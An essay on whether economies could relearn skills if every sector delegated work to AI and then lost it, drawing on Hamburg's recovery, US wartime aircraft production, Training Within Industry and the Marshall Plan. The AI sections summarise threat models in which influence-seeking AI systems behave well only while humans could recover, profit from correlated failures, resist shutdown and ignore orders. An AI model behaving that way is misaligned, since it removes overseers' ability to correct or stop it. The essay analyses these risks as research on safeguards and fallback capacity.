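# If every sector delegates to AI at once: what would be left to rebuild from

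## How economies regain lost abilities, and why AI might be different

A city, industry or country that loses the ability to produce things can regain it surprisingly quickly. In July and August 1943, Allied bombing raids set Hamburg on fire and destroyed about half of its buildings. The raids killed 40,000 people, under 3 per cent of the population at risk, and about half of the survivors left. The economist Jack Hirshleifer writes in Econlib that within days of the last attack, mainline trains were running and electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate again. The central bank reopened on the seventh day. Tank trucks still had to bring in water. Within a few months, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Hamburg had recovered 80 per cent of its former productivity.

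Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have described losses that might not be recovered this way. If people in every industry handed their work to AI and stopped doing it themselves, and the AI then failed or had to be removed, every industry would need to relearn its trade, and there might be no other industry or country that still had the skills to help. No single author makes this whole argument, which combines ideas from the economics of disasters with writing on AI that was mostly about something else.

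### Why devastated places recover

Long before Hamburg, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill remarked on "the great rapidity with which countries recover from a state of devastation", a line that Hirshleifer quotes. Mill did not find this surprising. In *Principles of Political Economy* he points out, crediting a Dr Chalmers, that most wealth is short-lived. People constantly eat food, wear out tools and replace both, so most of the wealth in England, by value, came from work done in the previous twelve months. The inhabitants would soon have used up and replaced most of what an invading army burns. Having to replace it without having used it is a real hardship, but they were already doing that work.

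Mill says this explanation depends mainly on most of the working population surviving the attack and not starving afterwards. The survivors also need the land, the sturdier buildings and "the same skill and knowledge which they had before". Hamburg fits well, since it lost half of its buildings but only a small fraction of its people. After a general handover of work to AI, the buildings, machines and people would still be there, but the skill that Mill assumed would survive might be gone.

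Mill considered what a community loses when a single trade gradually dies out. The owner and workers lose the benefit of what they knew about that business, and Mill counts this as the community's whole loss. The workers can still work, and the capital that employed them can employ them, or others, at something else. The loss is modest because they can move into other occupations, where people still know how to do the work.

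Hamburg had the same advantage on a larger scale. About half a million of its people moved permanently to other parts of Germany, which could still take them in. Hirshleifer builds on this to distinguish two kinds of disaster. A community-wide disaster, such as a flood, a tornado or a bombing raid, strikes one place while the larger society keeps working and acts as a safety net. A society-wide disaster, such as a famine, a destructive revolution, or defeat and subjugation after total war, damages the larger society itself. Community-wide disasters usually kill hundreds or thousands of people, and society-wide ones hundreds of thousands or millions. But Hirshleifer also counts hyperinflations and great depressions as society-wide, though they kill few people directly. A loss of skill across all industries would therefore qualify even if nobody died of it at first.

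Hirshleifer also lists what helps places recover. People give up less essential purchases, which frees resources for repair. Gifts, loans and insurance money almost always flow in from outside the damaged area. Reserve capacity matters more, especially in the long run: workers put in longer hours, retired people come back, children leave school to work, and machines run harder. People also use substitutes, such as tents for houses or trucks for buses. Finally, governments can suspend rules that get in the way.

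Most of this help would be weaker if people had lost skills. Outside support works only if people elsewhere still have the skill. Longer hours do little if workers don't know how to do the job, and substituting a cruder method requires someone who knows it. Retired workers might be the best reserve, but only while they are alive and remember how to do the work.

But skills are not enough by themselves, as Hirshleifer's main example of a society-wide disaster shows. From 1917 to 1921 the Bolsheviks tried to run Russia without markets or even money, a policy that historians call war communism. During the civil war industrial production fell to 20 per cent of its prewar level, and the area under cultivation to around 70 per cent. At first the Bolsheviks directly controlled only the large factories, mostly in the major cities, while private and cooperative arrangements kept a minimum of industry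 and trade going elsewhere. Things got worse after the Bolsheviks won the war, because they set about eliminating these arrangements and because many small capitalists who had stayed in the hope of a Soviet defeat left. Lenin admitted that the economic defeat was more serious than any the enemy commanders had inflicted. In mid-1921 the New Economic Policy restored money and allowed a good deal of private enterprise, and a substantial recovery followed almost immediately.

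Such a quick recovery suggests that Russians still knew how to farm and run workshops but had lacked arrangements that made the work worthwhile. Hirshleifer finds a milder version of the same problem in Germany and Japan around the end of the Second World War. Governments capped food prices, farmers delivered less food, townspeople left for the countryside and industrial output suffered, until reforms restored the price system. His account is short and clearly favorable to markets, but the timing in Russia supports it. Anyone rebuilding after a failure of AI would need working money, trade and public order as well as teachers. The Russian case also shows how much an economy can depend on a small part left untouched, since the final collapse came only when the government set about removing the private traders and small firms that had kept the economy going.

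### The argument about AI

Delegation here means leaving a task to AI so fully that people stop practising it, as in a hospital where nobody has read a scan unaided for ten years. A radiologist who compares an AI's reading of a scan with her own is only using AI. A reservoir is any untouched source of teachers, tools or surplus from which people can rebuild a lost ability, as the rest of Germany was for Hamburg. Much of what a reservoir offers is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and that many products and sectors then use, so a bank, a hospital and a shipping company may all depend on the same one.

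The argument then has five premises:

1. An economy that has lost an ability needs a reservoir to regain it within a reasonable time.
2. People can delegate work to AI in every sector.
3. Delegation erodes the skill of the people who used to do the work.
4. The sectors lose their skill within the same period, so that none is still intact when the others need it.
5. Something then forces people to do without the AI.

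If all of these are true, people would have to rebuild every sector at once with very little to rebuild from.

The idea that recovery needs a reservoir of skills extends Hirshleifer's safety net, which covers buildings and supplies. The extension is fairly natural, but Hirshleifer does not make it or say that recovery without outside help is impossible. Some societies, including ancient Crete and the Maya, never recovered, but others did, including Russia after 1921, which relied largely on its own people.

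*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the claim about every sector delegating at once. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. AI may come to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave them nowhere to move. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about influence more than skill. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that needs its citizens as taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears, and people may lose influence over the economy, culture and the state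 together. Each loss makes the others worse. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on shifting laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more.

In this scenario, people can lose their say even while the AI keeps working well, so a reader could accept all of it and still doubt the five premises. The part that directly concerns skill is what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people expect AI to take over a task, so firms stop training staff for it and individuals stop learning it. Skills could then start to decline before the AI was good enough to replace them. That would be especially serious for tacit knowledge, which survives only if each generation of practitioners teaches the next. Mill says that capital lasts through constant reproduction rather than preservation, and the same seems to be true of know-how,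 although Mill does not draw the comparison.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a feedback loop through which delegation leads to lost skill. When people hand more work to AI, they get less practice. If the skill fades without practice, working alone becomes less effective or takes more effort, so delegation looks more attractive and people hand over still more work. A similar loop affects checking. As an AI becomes more reliable, each check catches fewer errors, so checking is less worthwhile if it takes as much effort as before and errors do no more harm. People who check less may eventually lose the ability to check, which feeds back into the first loop.

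Loss of skill is not inevitable. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* allows that someone who does less of a job may become better at supervising it. It is less clear whether a good supervisor could do the job alone if the AI stopped. Psychologists who study automation have worried about this since the 1980s, because operators stay responsible for rare emergencies but lose the practice they would need to handle them. The loop also depends on skills fading at a noticeable rate, which presumably varies a great deal between skills such as riding a bicycle and landing an aircraft.

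The premise that all sectors delegate at about the same time has the weakest support. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that automation "may strike entire sectors at once", but the argument needs it to strike all sectors at once. If a country completely automated its banks in one decade and its building trades in another, each could help the other in turn. *Superintelligence Strategy* does argue that competition will spread automation widely. Firms that will not rely on AI fall behind those that do, and once AI sets the pace of business, other firms need it to keep up. Eventually, people "lose the skills needed to reassert command". The spillovers that Kulveit and colleagues describe between the economy, culture and the state also give reason to expect wide delegation. These arguments suggest that every sector will delegate sooner or later, but they don't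 show that all will do so within one working lifetime, which is roughly the window that matters if retired practitioners are to do the teaching.

Accounts of this kind also tend to assume that AI keeps improving without a break. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies this assumption in Kulveit and colleagues and in several similar papers. If progress stalled partway, people would keep doing the work that AI could not yet do well, and would keep the skills it requires.

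*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019), a widely discussed post on the forum LessWrong, describes a general failure with no way back. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines a world in which AI systems run much of business, law, government and the armed forces. Some of them fail now and then, and people prevent medium-sized problems by fixing the small ones. But as automation spreads, society passes a point after which it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning many automated systems failing together. Such a failure would be most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one breakdown could set off the next.

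Christiano attributes the failure to recover mainly to AI systems that have learned to seek influence, rather than to forgotten skills. As long as people can recover from a general failure, such systems do best by behaving as intended. Once people can't, the systems may gain from a collapse, and people who depend on them cannot easily get rid of them afterwards. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to prevent one. Another replied that a system might expect people to take its influence back if it waited, and gave the example of China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without any strong agreement among themselves. The exchange did not settle how likely such a failure is, and Christiano's own median expectation was that people would align AI well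 enough to avoid catastrophe.

The post also assumes that people are using AI fairly broadly, which Christiano thinks becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If AI went from useful to dangerous within a year or two, most hospitals, farms and building firms would have had no time to delegate to it, so their staff would still know their jobs. A very fast change might be worse in other ways, but it would leave more people with the skills to rebuild than a slow one would.

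Sienicki and Sienicki raise the question that connects these pieces in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of possible routes to catastrophe. They ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". An organisation may have legal authority over its AI system and physical access to the machines, and still be unable to stop using it because it has no other workable way of doing the job.

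They are careful about how much follows from this. They define the permanent loss of enough capacity for a viable civilisation as an event, *E*, and consider its probability given some hazardous process involving AI, *F*. The chance of avoiding the loss is then

*Q* = P(not *E* | *F*),

and the chance of suffering it is 1 − *Q*. A low *Q* is a forecast of high risk and does not mean that the loss has happened. Nor does a failure to recover by a certain date prove that recovery is impossible, and a recovered society need not have the same institutions or technology as the old one. Sienicki and Sienicki add that two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if one of them spares knowledge, coordination and the means of reconstruction. The five premises, if true, are reasons for thinking *Q* lower than the history of places like Hamburg would suggest. They do not bring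 it to zero. Populations differ in how far they depend on modern infrastructure, and people can rediscover things by trial and error, although that could take generations.

### Three ways of losing the AI

People might have to do without AI in at least three situations: it stops working, they switch it off because it is misaligned (it pursues aims its makers and users do not want), or it resists being switched off. People who can do the work unaided would be valuable in all three, but for different reasons.

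The AI might stop unexpectedly, for example because of a cyberattack or a fault in a foundation model that many sectors share. Substitutes would then have to be available immediately, in sufficient numbers, and with tools that work without the AI. How many a society needs depends mostly on how long the outage lasts. A hospital can get through a week with a few experienced people and a lot of overtime, much as Hamburg got through its water shortage with tank trucks. A long outage is harder, especially if AI was also running the power stations, networks and chip factories that engineers would need to restore it. People with the skills to run those systems would first have to get them going again.

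When an AI system is misaligned, the substitutes do much of their good before anyone switches it off, by making that decision easier to take. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a thoroughly automated economy to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and they expect the harm from using the off switch to keep growing. Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that affect whether people can interrupt a dangerous process: whether they can find it, whether they can observe what it is doing, whether they can isolate or stop the relevant parts, whether someone has the authority to order this, how heavily important services rely on the system, and whether there is independent capacity to fall back on. Trained people are part of that capacity, and without them a government might leave a system running even though it had good reason to distrust it.

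A deliberate shutdown has an advantage over an accident because people can plan it. They could retrain staff first, withdraw the AI from one sector at a time, and keep any other systems they still trusted. Sectors that still had the AI could support the one relearning to work without it. This would be harder if the danger were urgent or if every sector used the same untrustworthy model.

If the AI resists, competent nurses and accountants will not be enough to regain control. The system may be running in many places at once, and it may control equipment that people need in order to stop it. In the comments under his post, Christiano agreed with another researcher, Carl Shulman, that such a scenario could involve robot armies, and he stood by a description in which military leaders give an order and find it ignored. Skilled people could still keep food, power and communications going beyond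 the system's reach, so that its opponents did not depend on it for supplies. They would also be essential to any rebuilding afterwards.

People's ability to manage without AI may matter more before any conflict starts. If influence-seeking systems behave well for as long as people could recover from a general failure, that ability gives those systems a reason to keep behaving well. Christiano does not draw this conclusion, and it holds only for systems that weigh their prospects as his post describes.

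### The main replies

Critics can challenge the argument in several ways. Many people and firms may use AI without delegating to it, and so stay in practice. Others may keep working without it, even where competition makes that expensive. Sectors and countries may adopt AI at such different speeds that late adopters can still teach early ones. Governments and firms could also deliberately keep reserves. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend retained expertise, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives, and *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes the ability to fall back a condition of accountable delegation. If sectors rely on AI models from different makers, with different flaws, one model may fail while the rest keep working and help with the repair. And people may relearn old skills much faster than their predecessors first acquired them, using books, recordings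 and any AI tutors that still work.

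## United States war production, 1940–1945: skills from civilian industry

Several of these replies depend on an intact sector, meaning an industry or country that still has working skills, tools and surplus when others have lost theirs. American aircraft production in the Second World War is a well-documented case of one group of industries supplying another with such resources. The United States produced about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military. In 1944 it produced more than 96,000 military aircraft, which were generally much larger and more complex. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, credits new production methods more than any other factor for this growth, and many of those methods came from car making.

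Before the war, an order for fifty planes counted as large. Highly skilled mechanics built each plane from the ground up, adjusting the parts until they fitted. Car makers used parts uniform enough to fit without adjustment and moved each car past workers who each did one small job. Aircraft firms had little reason to copy these methods while orders stayed small and customers kept asking for changes.

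### From cars to bombers at Willow Run

Ford's plant at Willow Run, in Michigan, was the most ambitious early attempt to mass-produce aircraft. It made the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated Aircraft was already building in San Diego. Charles Sorensen, a senior Ford executive, went there to watch the work. In his memoirs, excerpted on the website Strategos, he recalls that it was many times more complicated than assembling a car but reminded him of Ford's workshop nearly thirty-five years earlier, when the firm made the Model N. Sorensen had lived through Ford's change from that way of working to mass production, which he could not have done in the aircraft industry.

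The Air Corps had wanted to place educational orders with car firms, contracts that would let them practise making aircraft. Aircraft firms objected because they feared new competitors, and the War Department deferred to them until 1940, according to another chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. In 1941 the Air Corps received $11 million for such orders with Ford, Chrysler and Hudson.

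Ford brought its own tools as well as its managers. Aircraft makers pressed sheet aluminium into form with shaped blocks called dies. They used soft metal dies because they thought these were gentler on the aluminium. Ford replaced them with hard steel dies, which were more precise, lasted longer and did not damage the metal, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum's account of the factory. Ford also replaced some riveted parts with castings, which were simpler and quicker to make. *Willow Run Bomber Plant* also describes how Sorensen's team divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and those into 69 subassemblies, then used this breakdown to work out the order of building.

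Car makers were used to freezing a design for at least a year, but they could not do this with the B-24 because the armed forces kept changing it, and each change required slow and expensive alterations to the production line. The Army Air Forces avoided some of these alterations by having manufacturers build a standard model and sending the finished planes to modification centres, where workers added armour, guns or radio equipment for a particular theatre of war. Aircraft firms were too busy to run all the centres, so the Army Air Forces turned to the commercial airlines, whose maintenance shops already had the necessary facilities.

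Ford started production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had sought. Production began in May 1942, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. In August 1943 the Army Air Forces was still confronting Ford about missed schedules. Sorensen had promised a bomber an hour, which established manufacturers thought preposterous. At the plant's peak, crews finished one every 63 minutes on average, according to The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber Wing Assembly*. The trade magazine Assembly dates peak production to 1944, when the plant could build 650 planes a month.

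Ford therefore took about two years from the start of production to reach the planned rate, and about three from the educational orders of 1941. That is close to the estimate for American arms production by William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, who allowed 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Ford eventually produced 8,685 Liberators, almost half of all those built, although 1,893 of these left Willow Run as kits for other plants to assemble.

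Engines suited the car makers better than airframes. Levenson (1944) explains in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, a report for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that engines were small enough for mass production, the armed forces needed them in great numbers, and their designs were relatively stable. An engine plant was essentially a giant machine shop, whereas an airframe plant was a high, wide hall for assembling large pieces. Buick, Chevrolet, Ford and Nash made Pratt & Whitney engines, Chrysler and Studebaker made Wright engines, and Packard made the Rolls-Royce Merlin. When employment in engine making peaked in early 1944, car companies managed half of the workers. Skills seem to have transferred most easily to the work that was most similar to what the companies had done before.

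The assembly line also reduced the skill most workers needed. Firms could hire many people who, according to *The Production Record*, could probably never have learned the whole trade of a 1939 aircraft worker in time. But this made skilled workers more necessary, because someone had to supervise the newcomers. Turnover was so high in 1942 that aircraft firms had to hire 2,100 workers to increase employment by 1,000. The Army Air Forces protected the core of experienced staff by requesting draft exemptions for key technicians, and once released men from active service to work in an engine plant.

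Managers were scarce too. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. Dividing a craft into simple jobs is a promising way to rebuild a lost industry quickly, but whoever divides it has to understand the whole craft.

### How quickly the plants learned

Aircraft plants needed less labour for each plane as they built more of them. Middleton (1945) measured this for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Wartime productivity changes in airframe industry*, and *BLS and the Marshall Plan* (Wasser and Dolfman, 2005) summarises the bureau's findings. Output per hour of labour rose by 27 to 35 per cent each time a plant doubled the total number of planes it had built. The rates were fairly similar across plants. Two plants could also reach similar output per hour when one did most of the work on a single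 line and the other built a series of subassemblies first.

If output per hour rises by a fraction *g* with each doubling, the hours of labour needed for the *N*th plane are

*h*(*N*) = *h*(*N*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*b*), where *b* = log₂(1 + *g*),

and *N*₀ is any earlier plane whose hours are known. Suppose that the gain is 30 per cent, so that *b* is about 0.38, and that the 100th plane takes 20,000 hours. The 200th then takes about 15,400 hours, the 400th about 11,800 and the 800th about 9,100. Each doubling cuts the hours by 23 per cent, but the first requires 100 more planes, the second 200 and the third 400. A plant that cannot get materials or tools will therefore learn slowly, because it takes so long to double its output.

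Actual plants improved by roughly this much. Building a B-24 at San Diego took 24,800 hours in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later, a drop that a 30 per cent curve would produce in about two doublings. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the hours needed for a B-17 fell from 35,400 to 18,600. Both plants belonged to established aircraft firms, so this kind of learning was not limited to car makers.

But the curve may exaggerate how much plants learned from experience. Officials tended to place orders with plants they expected to deliver, so the plants that built more planes did so partly because they were already efficient. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) finds in the wartime records that production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive than others the year before.

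To get round the problem, Ilzetzki looks for changes in orders that had nothing to do with a plant's efficiency. His monthly data cover 204 production lines, each a combination of plant and aircraft model. For each line, he uses the national output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters or transports. Strategy largely determined how many of each type the armed forces wanted. Demand for transports, for example, surged late, when ground operations expanded in the Pacific and Italy. Ilzetzki finds that 1 per cent more demand raised a line's output per hour by about a third of 1 per cent within a year.

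The effect was larger in plants that were already short of capacity. In plants that used their buildings and machines most heavily at the start, extra demand raised output per hour by about 60 per cent more than in other plants. It raised total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, by about twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". Hard-pressed plants sent more work to subcontractors and limited the rise in absenteeism better than others. They also seem to have been more willing to adopt mass production, although his evidence on that is only suggestive. He could not randomly assign plants to be busy or idle, and the busy ones were older on average, but the difference remained when he allowed for age.

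This gives some reason to hope that people would relearn quickly in an emergency, but subcontracting was possible only because firms elsewhere had spare workers and machines.

### Whether the learning lasted

The economist Alexander Field is much less impressed by wartime learning. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) calculates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 1.40 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941. He compares 1941 with 1948 because the economy was mostly on a peacetime footing in both years, since barely 5 per cent of the defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had occurred by December 1941. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates a steeper fall during the war itself, of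 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. He trusts the wartime figures less, because the government controlled prices and bombers were not sold in an ordinary market.

Field blames the decline mainly on sudden changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and interrupted production. He imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. Costs fall steadily while it builds B-24s, then production stops while factories retool. The first B-29s cost far more to make, and then their costs fall too. Costs would be falling in almost any month, yet the economy might end up less efficient than it began. Whether it did would depend on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth, and no market existed to set that value. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, points to Ford's 1927 switch from the Model T to the Model A, when output fell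 to 400,000 cars from about 1.55 million in 1926, although Ford knew as much about making cars as anyone.

Ilzetzki and Field can both be right about productivity because they measure different things. Ilzetzki compares production lines with one another, so he can show which plants gained most from extra orders but not whether manufacturing as a whole gained. Field uses totals, which cannot show which plants learned fastest.

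They differ more over how useful the learning was after the war. Field argues that most of it applied only to particular products that the country soon stopped making. He adds that this would be true even if manufacturing had become more efficient during the war. Ilzetzki finds that busy plants with large wartime output took out more patents in the following decade, but his productivity records end with the war. Rockoff mostly agrees with Field, though he suspects that success in the war made engineers and managers more confident. Field has the better evidence on whether the war raised manufacturing productivity in the long run.

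People rebuilding after a failure of AI would mostly be relearning how to make things they intended to keep making, such as food, medicines and electricity, so skills tied to one product would keep their value. Field's account of the changeover is a greater concern, because a general return to work without AI would put many industries through a changeover at the same time.

### Training supervisors to teach

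Training Within Industry, a federal programme for war contractors, tried to teach skills that any firm could use. The government set it up in August 1940, after the fall of France, because it expected war orders to grow just as the armed forces took experienced workers away. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022) describes the programme's three modules. Job Instructions taught supervisors how to train new workers and set standard procedures. Job Relations covered managing and motivating people, and Job Methods covered finding ways to improve a firm's existing methods.

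The programme's staff trained instructors, who trained supervisors, who trained everyone else. Most instructors were business people on loan from their employers. They took a fifty-hour course in classes of up to ten, first going through a module as pupils and then studying its principles and practising how to teach it. Each learned to teach only one module, which got them into factories sooner. They then visited firms in their own area and taught supervisors in groups of up to ten, in five two-hour meetings. The first meeting was a demonstration, and at the other four the supervisors also had to show how they would apply the method to their own jobs. The programme then encouraged the supervisors to train everyone else in the firm.

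This arrangement quickly turned a few teachers into many. If one staff member trained ten instructors in a fifty-hour course, and each instructor then taught twenty groups of ten supervisors, that one course would reach 2,000 supervisors. The programme never had more than 415 staff, many of them part-time, but 1,750,650 people had completed at least one module by 1945.

Even so, there were too few instructors. Of the 11,575 firms that applied, only 6,056 received any training, and Bianchi and Giorcelli use this shortage to estimate the training's effect. They compare trained and untrained firms in the same industry and county that had applied at the same time, from five years before the training to ten years after it. Whether a firm was trained depended largely on which instructors were available in its district. Its size, earlier performance and location did not predict whether it would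 be trained, and sales and productivity had followed the same path in both groups before the programme.

Within a year, firms that received a single training module had sales 5.3 per cent higher than untrained firms. The gap reached 21.7 per cent in the eighth year and had fallen to 16 per cent by the tenth, when productivity was 27 per cent higher. The Job Relations module had the largest effect. After ten years, 90 per cent of trained firms were still in business, compared with 64 per cent of untrained firms. The trained firms' suppliers and customers also became more productive and adopted similar practices.

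These are large effects for ten hours of teaching per supervisor. Bianchi and Giorcelli note that studies of management programmes in other countries have found effects at least as large, and many of the firms that applied were badly managed to begin with. In a comment on the paper, Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main results and found that they held under other statistical methods. But every firm in the comparison had asked for the training, so the results may not apply to reluctant firms.

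The gains lasted even though many of the trained managers left after the war, which suggests that firms had absorbed the methods into their routines. The gains are also consistent with Field's argument, because trained firms could outperform untrained ones while manufacturing as a whole became less productive, and knowing how to train a new worker is useful whatever the factory makes. *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (Giorcelli, 2023) describes how similar methods later reached Western Europe through managers' visits to American firms.

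Training Within Industry taught supervisors how to pass on a job that somebody in the firm already knew how to do. It shows how a few practitioners might rebuild a large workforce after a general loss of skill, but the method depends on someone still knowing the job.

### New skills and scarce machine tools

Most of the people who went to work in aircraft plants had never built planes before. Former practitioners might relearn a trade faster than these beginners learned theirs, so the wartime figures could be too pessimistic as a guide to rebuilding. They could also be too optimistic, because a core of people had never stopped doing the work. Engine plants employed only about 16,000 people at the beginning of 1940, nearly 90 per cent of them at Pratt & Whitney and Wright, but those two firms had working designs that car companies could copy.

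Intact industries also had customers of their own. In 1940 and 1941 many small firms that could have made aircraft parts preferred to keep making civilian goods, and some of the most suitable firms had valuable connections with car makers. They became willing to switch as supplies for civilian work ran short, and after Pearl Harbor the government cut civilian production so sharply that they had little choice.

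The shortage of machine tools (the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal parts) was harder to overcome. The industry that made them was small and highly specialised and could not expand easily. By October 1940 the Air Corps was asking the government to block exports of any tools that aircraft makers could use, but Britain and later the Soviet Union needed them too. In the spring of 1941 Ford and three other engine makers had fallen behind for lack of tools. The Martin company's bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by 1 January 1942 but had only half of its tools.

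After Pearl Harbor the government pooled the most common tools and allocated them to manufacturers, and by the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had most of what it needed. The shortage had lasted about two years, even though the toolmakers knew their trade and their factories were undamaged. If they too had delegated their work to AI and then lost the AI, they would have had to relearn toolmaking while every other industry waited for tools.

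## Marshall Plan technical assistance: skills from another country

American aircraft firms learned mass production from car makers in their own country, while managers from Western Europe went to the United States after the war to learn from its industry. Between 1948 and 1951 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, mostly as grants. A small part of the plan, known as technical assistance, brought Europeans to American factories to see how they were run.

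### From factory surveys to study tours

In May 1948 the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent James Silberman, its chief of productivity and technology development, to look at factories in England and France. According to Wasser and Dolfman, he and a colleague visited 35 English factories in five or six industries, and he concluded that the main problem was inefficient management. He came away from 16 French factories with much the same impression. Europeans tended to blame the war, but Silberman replied that European output per person had already fallen far behind the American level before the war began. The British economist Laszlo Rostas estimated that in 1935–1939 an American factory worker produced more than twice as much as a British one.

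The bureau's staff eventually observed about 200 European factories. They thought European science was at least as advanced as American science, but found that European factories used science much less than American ones did. Many engineers did not know about standardised parts, powered hand tools or time-and-motion study (timing the steps of a job to find a quicker way to do it). A 1949 survey of Italian firms, quoted in a 2016 draft of Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, estimated that plants employed 50 to 400 per cent more workers than their output required. Their machines often broke down because nobody maintained them thoroughly. The Marshall Plan's planners had assumed that new investment would soon raise European productivity to American levels, but the surveys suggested that it would not.

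Paul Hoffman, a former head of the car maker Studebaker, ran the agency in charge of the Marshall Plan. He and Sir Stafford Cripps, the British finance minister, founded the Anglo-American Council on Productivity to bring American methods to British industry. Other countries set up national productivity centres. Leading figures from government, business and the trade unions oversaw these centres, and local managers, engineers and economists staffed them. The American offices in Paris and Washington stayed small.

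Officials sent Americans to Europe and Europeans to America, but Silberman favoured sending Europeans. One of Hoffman's labour advisers summarised the reasoning in a December 1948 memo, arguing that a few American experts in France might make a few changes without correcting the basic situation, whereas a few thousand French managers and production staff who had seen American factories would encourage one another to copy them.

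A typical team had 15 to 20 members from different plants and countries, all in the same narrow branch of industry. They spent about a week getting to know one another and learning basic English, and then toured plants for four to six weeks. Each week included three days in factories, three days of writing and travelling, and a day off. The organisers chose host plants whose products would also sell in Europe, and which a European plant might match in size and standard of management in ten years. The hosts explained their current methods, although they sometimes kept their latest ones to themselves.

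Afterwards the team wrote a technical report for other plants in its industry, with drawings, photographs and figures such as output per workstation and machine idle time. The preparations could also be useful. French firms had always guarded their methods closely, and many French team members first visited one another's plants just before leaving for the United States.

Giorcelli counts 1,500 tours and about 24,000 visitors between 1952 and 1958, although some French teams had gone earlier. The technical assistance programme cost $300 million, and the United States paid only a third of it. The full $300 million was about 1.5 per cent of the $19.4 billion that Wasser and Dolfman give for the plan's capital costs. Giorcelli describes the $300 million as 2020 dollars, but the percentage is right only if the figure is in dollars of the time.

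European manufacturers could also consult 48 factory performance reports by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each showed how many hours of labour an American plant needed to make a product, with separate figures for every department and important operation, so a European manager could see where his own plant was slow. According to the introduction to the series, the reports were for manufacturers who already knew their industry's techniques, and they would not teach a novice how to set up or run a factory.

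Besides the tours, the programme offered loans for American machines that were not on sale in Europe. An American bottle-washing machine could wash and sterilise 200 bottles a minute, whereas a European one washed 50 in three minutes without sterilising them. Italian firms paid 5.5 per cent interest on these loans, compared with an average rate of 9 per cent in Italy. Their technicians could spend four to seven weeks in the United States learning to use the machines, and American experts visited participating firms for three years afterwards.

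British, French, German and Italian firms said that the programme raised their productivity by 5 to 10 per cent a year, and many reported gains of 25 per cent within a year of a tour, with hardly any new equipment. Silberman was still recommending the approach in 1992, when he co-wrote a report for the World Bank on repeating it in the former Soviet Union. But the yearly gains of 5 to 10 per cent were self-reported, and nobody at the time compared them with results at similar firms that had not taken part. Many European firms would probably have improved anyway as the economy recovered.

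### An accidental experiment in Italy

In Italy, a budget cut created the missing comparison. The United States planned to test the programme in five regions (Lombardy, Veneto, Tuscany, Campania and Sicily) before extending it nationwide. Manufacturers with 10 to 250 employees were eligible, and 3,624 of the 6,065 eligible firms applied in the first half of 1951. Of these, 809 wanted to send managers to the United States, 1,190 wanted machines and 1,625 wanted both. A committee rejected only 30 of the applicants.

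In December 1951, the United States cut the budget because it needed money for the Korean War. It kept the programme in only one province of each region (Monza, Vicenza, Pisa, Salerno and Palermo) and never extended it to the rest of Italy.

Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, compares applicants in the five provinces with firms elsewhere in the same regions that had applied for the same help. Her data cover the five years before the programme and the fifteen years after it. Both groups had applied without knowing that a cut was coming. This matters because ambitious managers are more likely to seek training and also more likely to do well without it, so comparing applicants with non-applicants would be misleading. American officials had deliberately picked provinces of average development. Before the programme, the two groups of firms were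 similar in size, sales, productivity and growth rate.

The Italian managers stayed for eight to twelve weeks, longer than most European visitors. They worked beside American managers three days a week and had lessons and seminars on three others. Machikita (2020), in *知識の方が長持ちする* ("Knowledge Lasts Longer"), reports one American instructor for every two visitors. Much of the teaching came from Training Within Industry, the wartime programme for American supervisors, with marketing and production planning added. Francesco Sartori, who came from a wool mill near Vicenza in 1953, said that Italians usually worked twice as long as Americans and finished half as much.

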